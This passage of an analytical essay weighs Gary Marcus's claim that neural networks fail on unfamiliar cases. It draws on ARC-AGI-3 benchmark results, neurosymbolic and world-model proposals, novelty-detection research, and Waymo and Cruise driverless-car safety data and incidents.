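Extra effort helped Astra a great deal with the Standard harness, but even medium effort was enough with the other. This suggests that most of what Astra lacked in the Standard test was memory of its own reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect in July. In one public game, no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compression.

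Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the higher score drew criticism because rival developers can't use the harness behind it. It also reports that an advance copy of OpenAI's announcement gave the score as 98.6 per cent, which later became 99.9. Two Stanford researchers attributed shifting figures like this to repeated testing in search of the best result. ARC Prize's table contains both numbers, one for maximum effort and the other for high effort, so OpenAI's headline figure was the best of several settings. Choosing the best made little difference, because all the settings in the table scored within 1.5 points of one another.

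The Standard harness tests every company's model the same way, so its score is the fairer basis for ranking models. But the higher score is at least as relevant to Marcus's argument, because the network's weights are the same in both tests and losing earlier reasoning between turns isn't a failure to generalize.

Zeng and colleagues report an even larger effect from a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happens in the game and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 per cent, though ARC Prize hasn't verified that figure. The researchers reran games with low scores at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raises the average. Developers can also study the public games, unlike the ones ARC Prize used for its own test.

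### From closed games to open-ended tasks

Astra's scores are the best evidence against the strong reading of Marcus's argument, which holds that learned systems cannot handle cases far from their training examples. ARC Prize built the games to be new and withheld the test games from the public. It also gave people and models the same unfamiliar games, a comparison missing from Marcus's parade example and Koopman's trailer example. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. Marcus once attributed the success of Atari programs partly to their chance to play the same game over and over. That explanation doesn't apply to Astra, which learned most of these games with less play than people needed.

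Someone who holds the strong reading can answer that the hidden games were near the training data. ARC Prize published a set of games in March, so developers had months to train on them or to generate others like them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had already complained that companies increasingly train on benchmarks or on synthetic data closely resembling them. Outsiders can't rule out that Astra was trained this way. If it was, each hidden game was new to Astra in the way that a new episode was new to Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network. Learning unstated rules within a familiar kind of game would still be a considerable ability, but it would be weaker evidence of how Astra would handle kinds of situation that nobody thought to train it for.

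Other results suggest that the improvement was uneven. According to Live Science, Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and did worse on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. If Astra had become much better at unfamiliar problems of all kinds, some of these scores might have risen. But the tests mostly use familiar kinds of work, so a real gain on unfamiliar problems could fail to show up in them.

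The weak reading, that nobody can rely on learned systems in unfamiliar cases, still holds, but for a different reason. ARC Prize cautions that its environments are closed and deterministic, and that a perfect score isn't proof of AGI. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful experiment can reveal a rule. Everything relevant is on the grid, and a wrong move uses up only a few actions. A household robot can't put a cat in a dishwasher to find out what happens.

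In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the release, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and welcomed its use of symbolic notes. He wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, and that nobody knew the answer. He expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to perform best where a program can verify the result. He called these views very tentative.

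OpenAI's own results loosely fit his expectation. Live Science reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business tasks across several applications. But the two tests differ in much more than how easily a program can check the answers, and a low score on a new benchmark may only mean that the benchmark is hard.

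Marcus also put predictions on record before Astra existed. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would manage ten tasks. Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no system had yet succeeded at any of them. One of the tasks is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. ARC-AGI-3 is a step towards that task, but its games are small and come from a single organization.

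Newer models have since been tested less rigorously. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lit keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the keyboard's two control apps, worked out how to change the lights and detect turns of the knob, and wrote six working games on the first attempt. Because the device was unfamiliar and the request unusual, the result is hard to reconcile with the strong reading, unless training on reading code and writing games counts as covering the task. However, this was a single demonstration by an enthusiast with early access, which is the sort of evidence Marcus warns about.

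Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, and beat most systems built specifically to control robots. The article says that the model improved even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. Astra scored 29.8 per cent, so its near-perfect play in ARC Prize's games evidently did not give it comparable skill at controlling a simulated robot.

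Mollick thinks the remaining gaps in models like Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They will also be harder to count. Trick questions like the one about the kiwis take seconds to ask and mark, but measuring how often a model mishandles long, unusual tasks means setting many of them and having someone competent judge each result.

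## The reply that a different design is needed

Marcus described his alternative to ever-larger training sets in 2020, and compared it to a video game. A game program keeps a record of where each character is, how healthy it is and what it is carrying. It updates the record after every input and uses it to work out what happens next. Marcus wants AI to maintain and use internal models of the real world in the same way. Besides the models themselves, this requires a way to combine learning with symbols, a large store of abstract and often causal knowledge, and the ability to reason. He doubts that any system without something like this will be reliable when circumstances differ from its training data.

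Others would rather change the neural network, let a system work longer on each new case, or teach it to recognize cases it can't handle.

### A rule about any big thing

The symbolic part of Marcus's proposal works like school algebra. In y = x + 2, the variable x is a placeholder, and binding it to a number such as 7 gives an answer. The operation "add 2" works for any number, even one that no one has used before. Marcus told Hoffmann that neural networks learn something more like a list of even numbers than the meaning of "even number".

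His rule "don't run into big things" might look like this in a driverless car:

if x is in the car's path and x is more than half a metre tall, then brake

Suppose the car encounters an overturned trailer, and its perception software outputs "object 17, in path, 2.5 metres tall". The program binds x to object 17, finds that both conditions hold, and brakes. It can do this without identifying object 17 as a trailer. A network that goes straight from camera images to braking would have to learn from examples to brake for an image like this one.

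But the rule can run only after a perception network has turned millions of brightness values into "object 17, in path, 2.5 metres tall". If the network classifies the side of the trailer as sky, it outputs no object 17 and the car doesn't brake. A reader of Marcus's 2024 post on outliers raised this objection, asking how he would connect the symbols to things in the world. Cognitive scientists call this the symbol-grounding problem. Stevan Harnad, who named it in 1990, compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols.

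In a hybrid, the neural network links the rule to what the sensors detect, so the hybrid inherits the weakness of networks on unusual inputs. The rule still makes the network's job easier. "Something tall and solid" is a far broader category than "overturned double trailer", and any city's recordings contain plenty of examples. A distance sensor can even detect a solid object without classifying it. But the rule is too simple. A cloud of steam can be big but harmless to drive through, and a child is small but must not be hit. Someone therefore has to add exceptions, and applying each exception again depends on recognizing what is there.

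The Tufts University robot study that Marcus quotes also tested a hybrid that combined learning with a symbolic planner. The hybrid completed the three-block Tower of Hanoi 95 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as the best purely neural model. It also succeeded 78 per cent of the time on a four-block version that it had not trained on and that the neural models failed. This is good evidence that symbols help with larger versions of a familiar problem. But the Tower of Hanoi is ideal for a planner because it has a short, complete list of rules, and no such list exists for what happens on a street.

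### Where the rules come from

Handwritten rules can also fail in unusual cases. Douglas Lenat, who started the CYC project, often gave the example of a medical program that would diagnose measles if someone described a rusty car to it. Its rules about spots could be sound, but nobody had written a rule that patients must be alive. Lenat intended CYC to supply that kind of background knowledge, but Marcus concedes that its results have not been compelling.

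The same thing can happen when people write instructions for a modern language model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a game the designers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one. The designers had put their understanding of the first game into the harness, and that understanding was useless in the second.

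Marcus expects a robust system to learn most of its knowledge, including that lighters start fires and dry cotton balls don't, rather than rely on people to write all the rules. But he acknowledges that symbol manipulation lacks a satisfactory account of learning, which is why he wants to combine it with neural networks. His design therefore explains how a system could apply a general rule to an unfamiliar case, but it explains much less about how the system would acquire the rule.

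Marcus also uses "neurosymbolic" very broadly. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he applies it to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Leaked source code showed that part of the product is a large set of if-then instructions with 486 branch points, and he took this as proof that Anthropic had adopted the approach he had recommended for 25 years. He says that any model that calls a program uses symbolic AI for part of the work.

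If the term is this broad, almost every commercial AI product counts as a hybrid because it contains ordinary software. That makes the claim that hybrids will win hard to refute. A more useful test is to compare the same network's performance on unfamiliar cases with and without a symbolic component.

### Causes and modules

Yoshua Bengio's proposals keep the neural network but change what it learns. One, which he published with several colleagues in 2019, uses changes in the data to discover causes.

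A learner can store how common each altitude is and how temperature depends on altitude, or it can store how common each temperature is and how altitude depends on temperature. Both describe the same data equally well. But if the learner moves to a more mountainous country, it only has to correct how common each altitude is in the first description, because high places are still cold for the same reasons, while both parts of the second must change.

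If both quantities have ten possible values, a learner using the causal description has to relearn 9 numbers, while a learner using the other has to relearn 99 (9 for the temperatures and 90 for how altitude depends on them). The causal learner therefore needs fewer examples to adjust. Bengio and his colleagues used the speed of adjustment to work out which quantity was the cause. Their experiments used small artificial problems, mostly with two variables, far fewer than a street has.

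In another paper from 2019, Anirudh Goyal, Bengio and others divided a recurrent network into modules with separate weights. At each step, only the modules most relevant to the input update, and the rest keep their previous state. Ideally, one module would handle the horse and another the snow, so that a horse in snow would need no new learning. The modular network did better than an ordinary one when it had to remember symbols for longer than in training, or predict the paths of more bouncing balls than in training.

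Many of the largest language models now also activate only some of their parts for each piece of text. But their designers did this mainly to save computing power, and the parts don't correspond neatly to separate causes or objects.

Marcus is sympathetic to both ideas but doesn't think they will be enough. He guesses that causal learning will only work if designers build in some constraints on how the system represents causes, which would probably make the system a hybrid. Bengio's 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI" moves some way in that direction. One part of the system generates causal theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. The proposal is a plan, so it doesn't yet provide evidence of how well such a system copes with unusual cases.

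### Learning to predict what happens next

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, proposes that machines learn a world model mainly by watching video. A network trained to predict every pixel wastes capacity on details nobody could predict, such as the movement of individual leaves. In LeCun's design, one network compresses each scene to a list of numbers, which can leave out unpredictable details, and a second network predicts the list for what comes next.

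A robot can use such a model to plan. It receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible movements, and makes the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Then it looks again and repeats the process. In an unfamiliar room, it can compare actions it has never taken there, as long as its predictions are still accurate.

In June 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. They tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. According to Meta, it succeeded 65 to 80 per cent of the time at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects.

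That is a success on new objects in new places, and it took very little robot data. But the tasks were short, and the researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well. A world model is itself a trained network, so its predictions can also fail on unusual inputs. Meta also published a test that uses pairs of videos, with one video in each pair showing something physically impossible. People scored nearly perfectly, while most models did no better than guessing.

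Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, beat most specialized robot-control systems on a simulated test in 2026. That result weakens the claim that only a machine trained to predict the physical world can learn to act in it, though it doesn't rule out LeCun's design.

In January 2026 LeCun joined a company working on reasoning and world models. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus said that the company sounded neurosymbolic and presented the move as a vindication. A world model that consists of learned lists of numbers isn't the kind Marcus described, which keeps explicit records of objects and their properties. LeCun's move also isn't evidence that either design works.

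### Working on the new case itself

All these designs try to prepare a system for unfamiliar cases in advance, but a system can also do more work after a case arrives. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), one of the prize-winning entries in 2025 adjusted its network's weights separately for each puzzle.

ARC puzzles make this possible because each one comes with a few solved examples. If a puzzle has three, a program can hide the answer to one and train the network to work it out from the other two. It can also rotate the grids and swap their colours to make hundreds of practice versions. The network then answers the real question, and the program discards the adjusted weights before the next puzzle. This partly gets around the first step of Marcus's argument, that a network works only near its training examples, by adding examples from the new puzzle to the training.

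The entry, from the team MindsAI, scored 12.64 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. It needed solved examples of the new problem and time to practise on them. A driver who comes across a parade has no solved examples to learn from and no time to practise.

Other systems search for a rule without changing the weights. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes one that uses the language model Grok 4. The model writes 30 possible sets of instructions for solving a puzzle. If none of them reproduces the solved examples perfectly, it revises each of the best five. If that fails, it writes five new sets based on the five best together, for up to 40 attempts. Berman had earlier used the programming language Python for the instructions but switched to English.

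This helps so much because the chance of getting at least one right answer grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 is right is 79 per cent (1 − 0.95^30). The solved examples then help identify it. Without a way to check the attempts, it would be hard to tell a right one from the wrong ones. More attempts also won't help if the model never produces the right sort of rule.

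Having the model write programs makes the checking more exact. A system from the company Poetiq, described in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, has a language model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, and fixes the errors. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) tested the same models with and without the company's code-running software, a comparison that is needed because Marcus uses "neurosymbolic" broadly. The software raised GPT-5.2's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by 10 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20. The network still had to supply the ideas, but these figures, which are the company's own, suggest that part of what the models lacked was a reliable way to carry out and test them.

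### AlexNot, a solver without a network

Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program with no neural network, to see how much symbols can do alone and what deep learning is missing. They describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026).

For each new puzzle, AlexNot searches for a short program that turns each example's first grid into its second. It treats this as a compression problem. If every example moves a shape three squares to the right, "move three right" is much shorter than a list of all the output squares. A program that only memorized the examples would be as long as the list, so the search favours rules that might work on the next grid. AlexNot changes and recombines promising programs over many rounds, guided by small hand-written routines that detect basic patterns. It produces several possible answers with a rough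 probability for each, and a person can read every program it tried.

AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. The top three entries in the 2025 competition scored 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 per cent on hidden puzzles, and ARC Prize lists their cost as $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much. Case and Danger call AlexNot's score "on par" with these three. It is just above the third score but little more than half the first, and scores on public and hidden puzzles aren't directly comparable.

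AlexNot combined with the winning 2025 system, a neural network, scored 31.53 per cent on the competition's leaderboard. The winning system alone scored 24.0 per cent in the final ranking. Some of the difference may be because the scores were measured on different puzzles, but the combination probably did better because each system tends to solve puzzles the other doesn't. The combined score supports Marcus's case for hybrids more than AlexNot's score alone does. Case and Danger don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

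AlexNot also shows how much well-chosen built-in knowledge can achieve. ARC's designers restricted the puzzles to basic concepts such as movement, counting and sameness, so the programmers knew roughly which routines to write. Built-in knowledge helps neural networks too. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small transformer designed around two-dimensional grids. Training it from scratch and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. It solved about 76 per cent of the public puzzles in the first ARC collection but only about 17 per cent in the second.

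Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (March 2026) compared 82 approaches and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for symbolic, hybrid and neural systems alike. They took this as evidence of fundamental limitations. By July, however, the best language models were scoring above 90 per cent on both. The drop therefore did not reflect a permanent limit of neural networks, but the comparison still counts against the idea that adding symbols is enough to make a system robust to harder puzzles.

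### Recognizing that a case is new

A system that can't handle a case could at least notice this and slow down, stop or ask a person for help. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has worked on this problem for many years, partly because he met it when developing software to identify insects.

Dietterich's group trained a classifier to identify stream insects, which reveal how polluted the water is. It was about 90 per cent accurate on the 54 kinds it had learned, but there are about 76,000 species of freshwater insect (Dietterich, 2024, *AI in Open Worlds*), and it would assign any of the others to one of its 54 categories. In 2011 the researchers estimated that it would mistake 20 per cent of insects of new kinds for familiar ones and 20 per cent of familiar insects for new ones, and they concluded that it wasn't usable.

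If novel scenes are rare, a detector with a 20 per cent error rate will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one street scene in 1,000 is novel. In a million scenes, the detector would catch 800 of the 1,000 novel ones but also raise about 200,000 false alarms on familiar ones, so only about one alarm in 250 would be real. A car that stopped at every alarm would make little progress, and a person responding to them would soon stop paying attention.

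A detector gives each input an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest training example. Another method is to train a network to compress and rebuild its input, since a poor reconstruction is a sign of novelty. An experimental van called NavLab used this method in the early 1990s. A poor reconstruction of the road view was a reason not to trust the network's steering.

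Modern detectors often use the classifier's own output. Before a classifier gives probabilities, it calculates a total for each category k:

total for k = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + wₙzₙ

Each z measures how strongly the network has detected a feature, and each w is a weight learned for that category. If an ordinary photograph of a dog gives totals of 9 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", and a photograph of an unfamiliar animal gives 4 and 3.5, a detector with a threshold of 5 for the highest total will accept the first and flag the second. When even the highest total is low, nothing in the picture matches any category well.

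Dietterich reports a comparison of six scores on a network that had learned 80 categories of image, using 20 other categories as the new cases. The measure was the probability that a detector gives a random new image a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, so guessing would get 0.5:

| Anomaly score | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.72 |
| Spread of the probabilities | 0.68 |
| Highest probability | 0.67 |
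| Highest probability, with a separate yes-or-no output for each category | 0.63 |
| Isolation forest (how easily an image separates from the rest) | 0.51 |
| Distance to neighbours | 0.44 |

The distance method fails because a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its own categories apart. Training pushes familiar images out from the centre of the space those features define, each category in its own direction. New images activate few of the features, so most of them stay near the centre, surrounded by the familiar ones, rather than far away as one would expect.

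Dietterich concluded that such a network detects the absence of familiarity, not novelty. If it wasn't trained on elephants, it doesn't detect an elephant's trunk and tusks, and only fails to find the features it learned in training. He tested this by blurring the main object in each picture and checking which features changed. As he had predicted, the highest total came mostly from features that detected something on the object and counted in favour of a category.

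This makes some errors predictable. An elephant with wings still has all the features a network uses to recognize an elephant, so the detector does not register the wings. A familiar object half hidden behind a van may look new because some of its features are missing. Many new images are grouped with familiar ones because they happen to activate the same features. Across several studies, detectors based on the highest total scored between 0.73 and 0.91.

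A detector is therefore a trained system with its own unusual cases. It works best when a new object looks unlike anything in its training data, and worst when the object closely resembles something familiar but calls for a different response. Dietterich expects broader training to help. A network trained on many pictures may have the features to distinguish a Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel in the middle, from the kinds of objects it was trained on, even if those pictures included no Onewheels.

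Language models can make the same kind of mistake. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at ARC-AGI-3 games. The models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Frogger, and a model that makes this mistake has no reason to ask for help. GPT-5.5 noticed what looked like bricks and a paddle, decided that it might be playing Breakout, and wasted its moves on that mistaken theory.

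Some dangers don't show up as unusual inputs. Dietterich imagines a car that must stay two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, and the car's records show that it kept its distance. To learn from this near miss, the system would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. That requires a model of cause and effect, so better detection may depend on the same abilities that Marcus wants for reasoning.

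### The dispute over Astra's notes

GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 looked like the best evidence yet for Marcus's proposal. ARC Prize reported that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. It wrote logical rules for how each game worked and made up a shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan moves. In one game it recorded the level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of the moving parts in notes such as "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". It also listed which control carried out each operation.

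Models released only months earlier had been much worse at this. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never learned that it had to line up the container before pouring.

Marcus called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models. A defender of deep learning can answer that Astra is what Bengio bet on in 2019, a network that acquires symbol-like reasoning through training. In his 2022 exchange with Marcus on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander had suggested that people do something similar. He thinks what we call a world model is a collection of messy thought patterns that, when they work well, come close to the formal version.

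Both sides could be right, because Marcus makes two separate claims. He argues that a robust system must have variables and operations that apply to whatever those variables hold. He also argues that standard deep learning won't produce these, so engineers should add them. Astra might support the first claim and count against the second. Marcus allowed for this in 2020, when he wrote that a successful network would be a victory for both neural networks and symbols if its parts turned out to match symbol manipulation, and a defeat for symbols if none of them did.

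The notes alone don't show whether Astra uses them to choose its moves. Its training text presumably included a lot of algebra and computer code, so it could have learned to write in that style without relying on the notation. Researchers could test this by secretly changing a note, such as a recorded length from 1 to 2. If Astra then makes the moves that would be right for 2, the notes guide its play. If it plays as before, they are more like a commentary.

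Astra scored much higher when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning as well as its notes, so the notes don't fully account for its performance either. That reasoning may use the same notation, or it may work quite differently.

To find out whether Astra has something like variables, researchers would have to examine the network's internal activity. If it does, part of that activity should represent "the thing that moves", whichever object that is. If researchers change the object represented there from a red block to a blue one, Astra's next move should change accordingly, and the same should work with objects that never appeared in training. Only someone with access to the weights can run this experiment, and Marcus complains that little is known about how the system works.

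Whether engineers had to add the machinery depends on how OpenAI built and trained the model. Marcus's second claim looks doubtful if Astra is a standard network that learned from general text and from trying problems. It is more plausible if OpenAI added a symbolic component, or trained the model on many games that people had already solved in this notation. The clearest evidence would come from training two models that differ only in whether they had such help, then comparing them on unfamiliar games without any tools for running code.

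Outsiders can still test how general the ability is. A rule that works on variables should apply whether a puzzle has 3 moving parts or 30, and whether or not its colours and controls have been swapped. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private test of this kind on Claude Opus 5, which had also begun translating games into algebra. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules before it made a move. But it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game whose rules combined in a more unusual way. Guanghan Ning, who made the test, said the pattern fits a model trained on data from that genre of game, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. If Astra showed the same pattern, its symbolic notes would be much weaker evidence of a general ability to model new situations.

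## Driverless cars as the test case

Driving is a harder test than games of how machines handle the unexpected, because nobody decides what new situations will come up on a street the way a designer does in a game. Companies also have to report crashes and defects to regulators, so much of the evidence is public.

### What Marcus predicted

In 2016, Marcus warned that snow, rain and unfamiliar things were difficult for driverless cars. He said the big triumph at Google's car project in late 2015 had been getting the cars to recognize leaves, and he expected many more problems like that, each too rare to provide much data.

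In August 2023 a California regulator allowed General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to run driverless taxis across San Francisco at any hour. Within a week, a Cruise car drove into wet concrete at some roadworks and got stuck. Marcus wrote that it was "insane" to expand without a solution to such edge cases, and that similar failures would probably continue for years.

Wet concrete is a good example for Marcus's argument because it looks much like a road, but it is an awkward one for his rule "don't run into big things", since nothing big was in the way. A person would work out what the surface was from the cones and workers around it.

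A more serious case followed that October, when a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software had registered a collision from the side, so the car pulled over, as it would after an ordinary crash, and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors gave up on the service in December 2024.

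Koopman blamed the crash involving the overturned double trailer on a failure of recognition, and Marcus quotes him as also saying that the lights were in unusual positions. But the car was a Tesla using Autopilot, which assists a driver who is supposed to watch the road, and it had no laser sensor to measure the distance to a solid object. The crash is therefore weaker evidence about driverless taxis, which have such sensors.

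### Why safety takes so many miles to prove

A handful of memorable failures can't show whether a car is dangerous, and a few million quiet miles can't show that it's safe. Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out in 2016 how many miles would be enough. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's chance of a death in any one mile is p, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet is safer than average, a company needs so many death-free miles that an average fleet would have only a 5 per cent chance of matching it:

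(1 − p)^n = 0.05, with p = 1.09 / 100,000,000

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the driving would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, but that doesn't mean the company is close to proving its case. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of vehicles at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo did not cause the crash, but a count of all deaths in crashes involving its cars has to include that death. The figure of 1.09 also covers all American roads, including country roads and freeways, while Waymo's cars drove their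 271 million miles on city streets. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The calculation also assumes that the fleet stays the same. Waymo regularly replaces its software, and a new version can introduce a fault, so millions of miles driven with last year's software are only indirect evidence about this year's.

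Unusual cases are even harder to check one by one. If a hazard occurs once in a billion miles, a fleet that has driven 271 million miles has a 76 per cent chance of never having met it. Yet American drivers, who cover about 3 trillion miles a year, meet it roughly 3,000 times a year.

A large fleet meets odd things much more often than any one person. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives Waymo's estimate that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime. Waymo has said its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so something that happens to a driver once in a lifetime happens to the fleet nearly five times a week.

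### Waymo's safety figures

Injuries are common enough to measure. The table shows how much lower Waymo's crash rates were than those of human drivers in three analyses:

| Type of crash | Peer-reviewed study, 56 million miles | Waymo's latest figures, 271 million miles | Insurers' institute, 50 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% | 95% | – |
| Any injury | – | 82% | 81% |
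| Injury at a junction | 96% | 96% | – |
| Pedestrian injured | 92% | 93% | – |
| Cyclist injured | 82% | 86% | – |
| Motorcyclist injured | 82% | 82% | – |
| Any crash a person would report to the police | – | – | 68% |

Waymo's own researchers carried out the latest analysis and the peer-reviewed study, which eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarizes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, carried out the third study independently, using federal crash reports, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Driverless companies have to report even slight bumps, so the IIHS researchers judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They still relied on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

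These comparisons depend on the human benchmark. Waymo calculates it from police records and mileage for passenger cars in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes never reach the police. In its figures to March 2026, human drivers have 3.91 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.71. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.7, and Waymo's rate would be about 73 per cent lower instead of 82, which is still a large difference. The figures for serious injuries don't use the correction.

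The smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48 per cent, was in rear-end collisions. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, and a careful driver can't do much to avoid being hit from behind. The benchmark predicted 60 single-vehicle crashes, and Waymo had 2.

The results vary by city. The IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and, from a small sample, 4 per cent more in Austin. Waymo itself reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because they cover different periods and count different crashes, but the definition of a crash greatly affects the result.

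According to Infobae, some critics object that the average human driver is too easy a standard. The average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so beating it may mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Koopman thinks overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the drivers already on the road shows what difference its cars make. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compares its cars with people driving the newest models.

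The comparison doesn't cover driving in snow, one of Marcus's 2016 examples, because Waymo's cities had no significant snow. It also doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in November 2025.

By late 2026 the company had more than 4,000 cars in 15 American metropolitan areas and provided over half a million trips a week. This expansion has not caused the carnage on city streets that sceptics predicted, but it has produced a series of failures that regulators have described in detail.

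### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops, turns on its flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign, other drivers must wait. In September 2025, Waymo cars began stopping for school buses and then driving on too early. One passed a bus in Austin while a student was still crossing the road.

A recall in the United States can consist of just a software update, and Waymo announced one for 3,067 cars that December. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, traces the fault to a feature meant to keep cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem, until a software release in August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a waiting car sometimes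 calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to get out of the way.

School buses stop every school day, so the situation was not new, and the car had recognized that it should stop. It failed because a reasonable rule took priority over a more important one after another part of the system changed. More recordings of school buses would not obviously have prevented the failure, and neither would adding rules in general, because a rule was part of the cause.

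Waymo changed the order of priority in an update that reached every car by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. According to the federal accident investigators' preliminary report, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a question to Waymo's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

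Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, so in this case the driverless car did better than they did until a person gave it the wrong answer.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

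### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had prepared for broken traffic lights. Its cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. That day they got through more than 7,000 such junctions.

A driverless car sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it has interpreted a junction correctly. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that these requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Cars waited where they were and added to the traffic jams. Twenty employees who each took a minute per request could answer 1,200 an hour. If 3,000 requests arrived in the first hour, the last car would wait an hour and a half for an answer.

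One dark traffic signal is a familiar case, but having so many at once was new, and a system that handles each one correctly can still fail when they occur together. The usual calculations about rare events assume that cases turn up independently, but a power cut presents hundreds of cars with the same rare case at once. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted in its analysis that some taxis were blocking one another, and that untangling them is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

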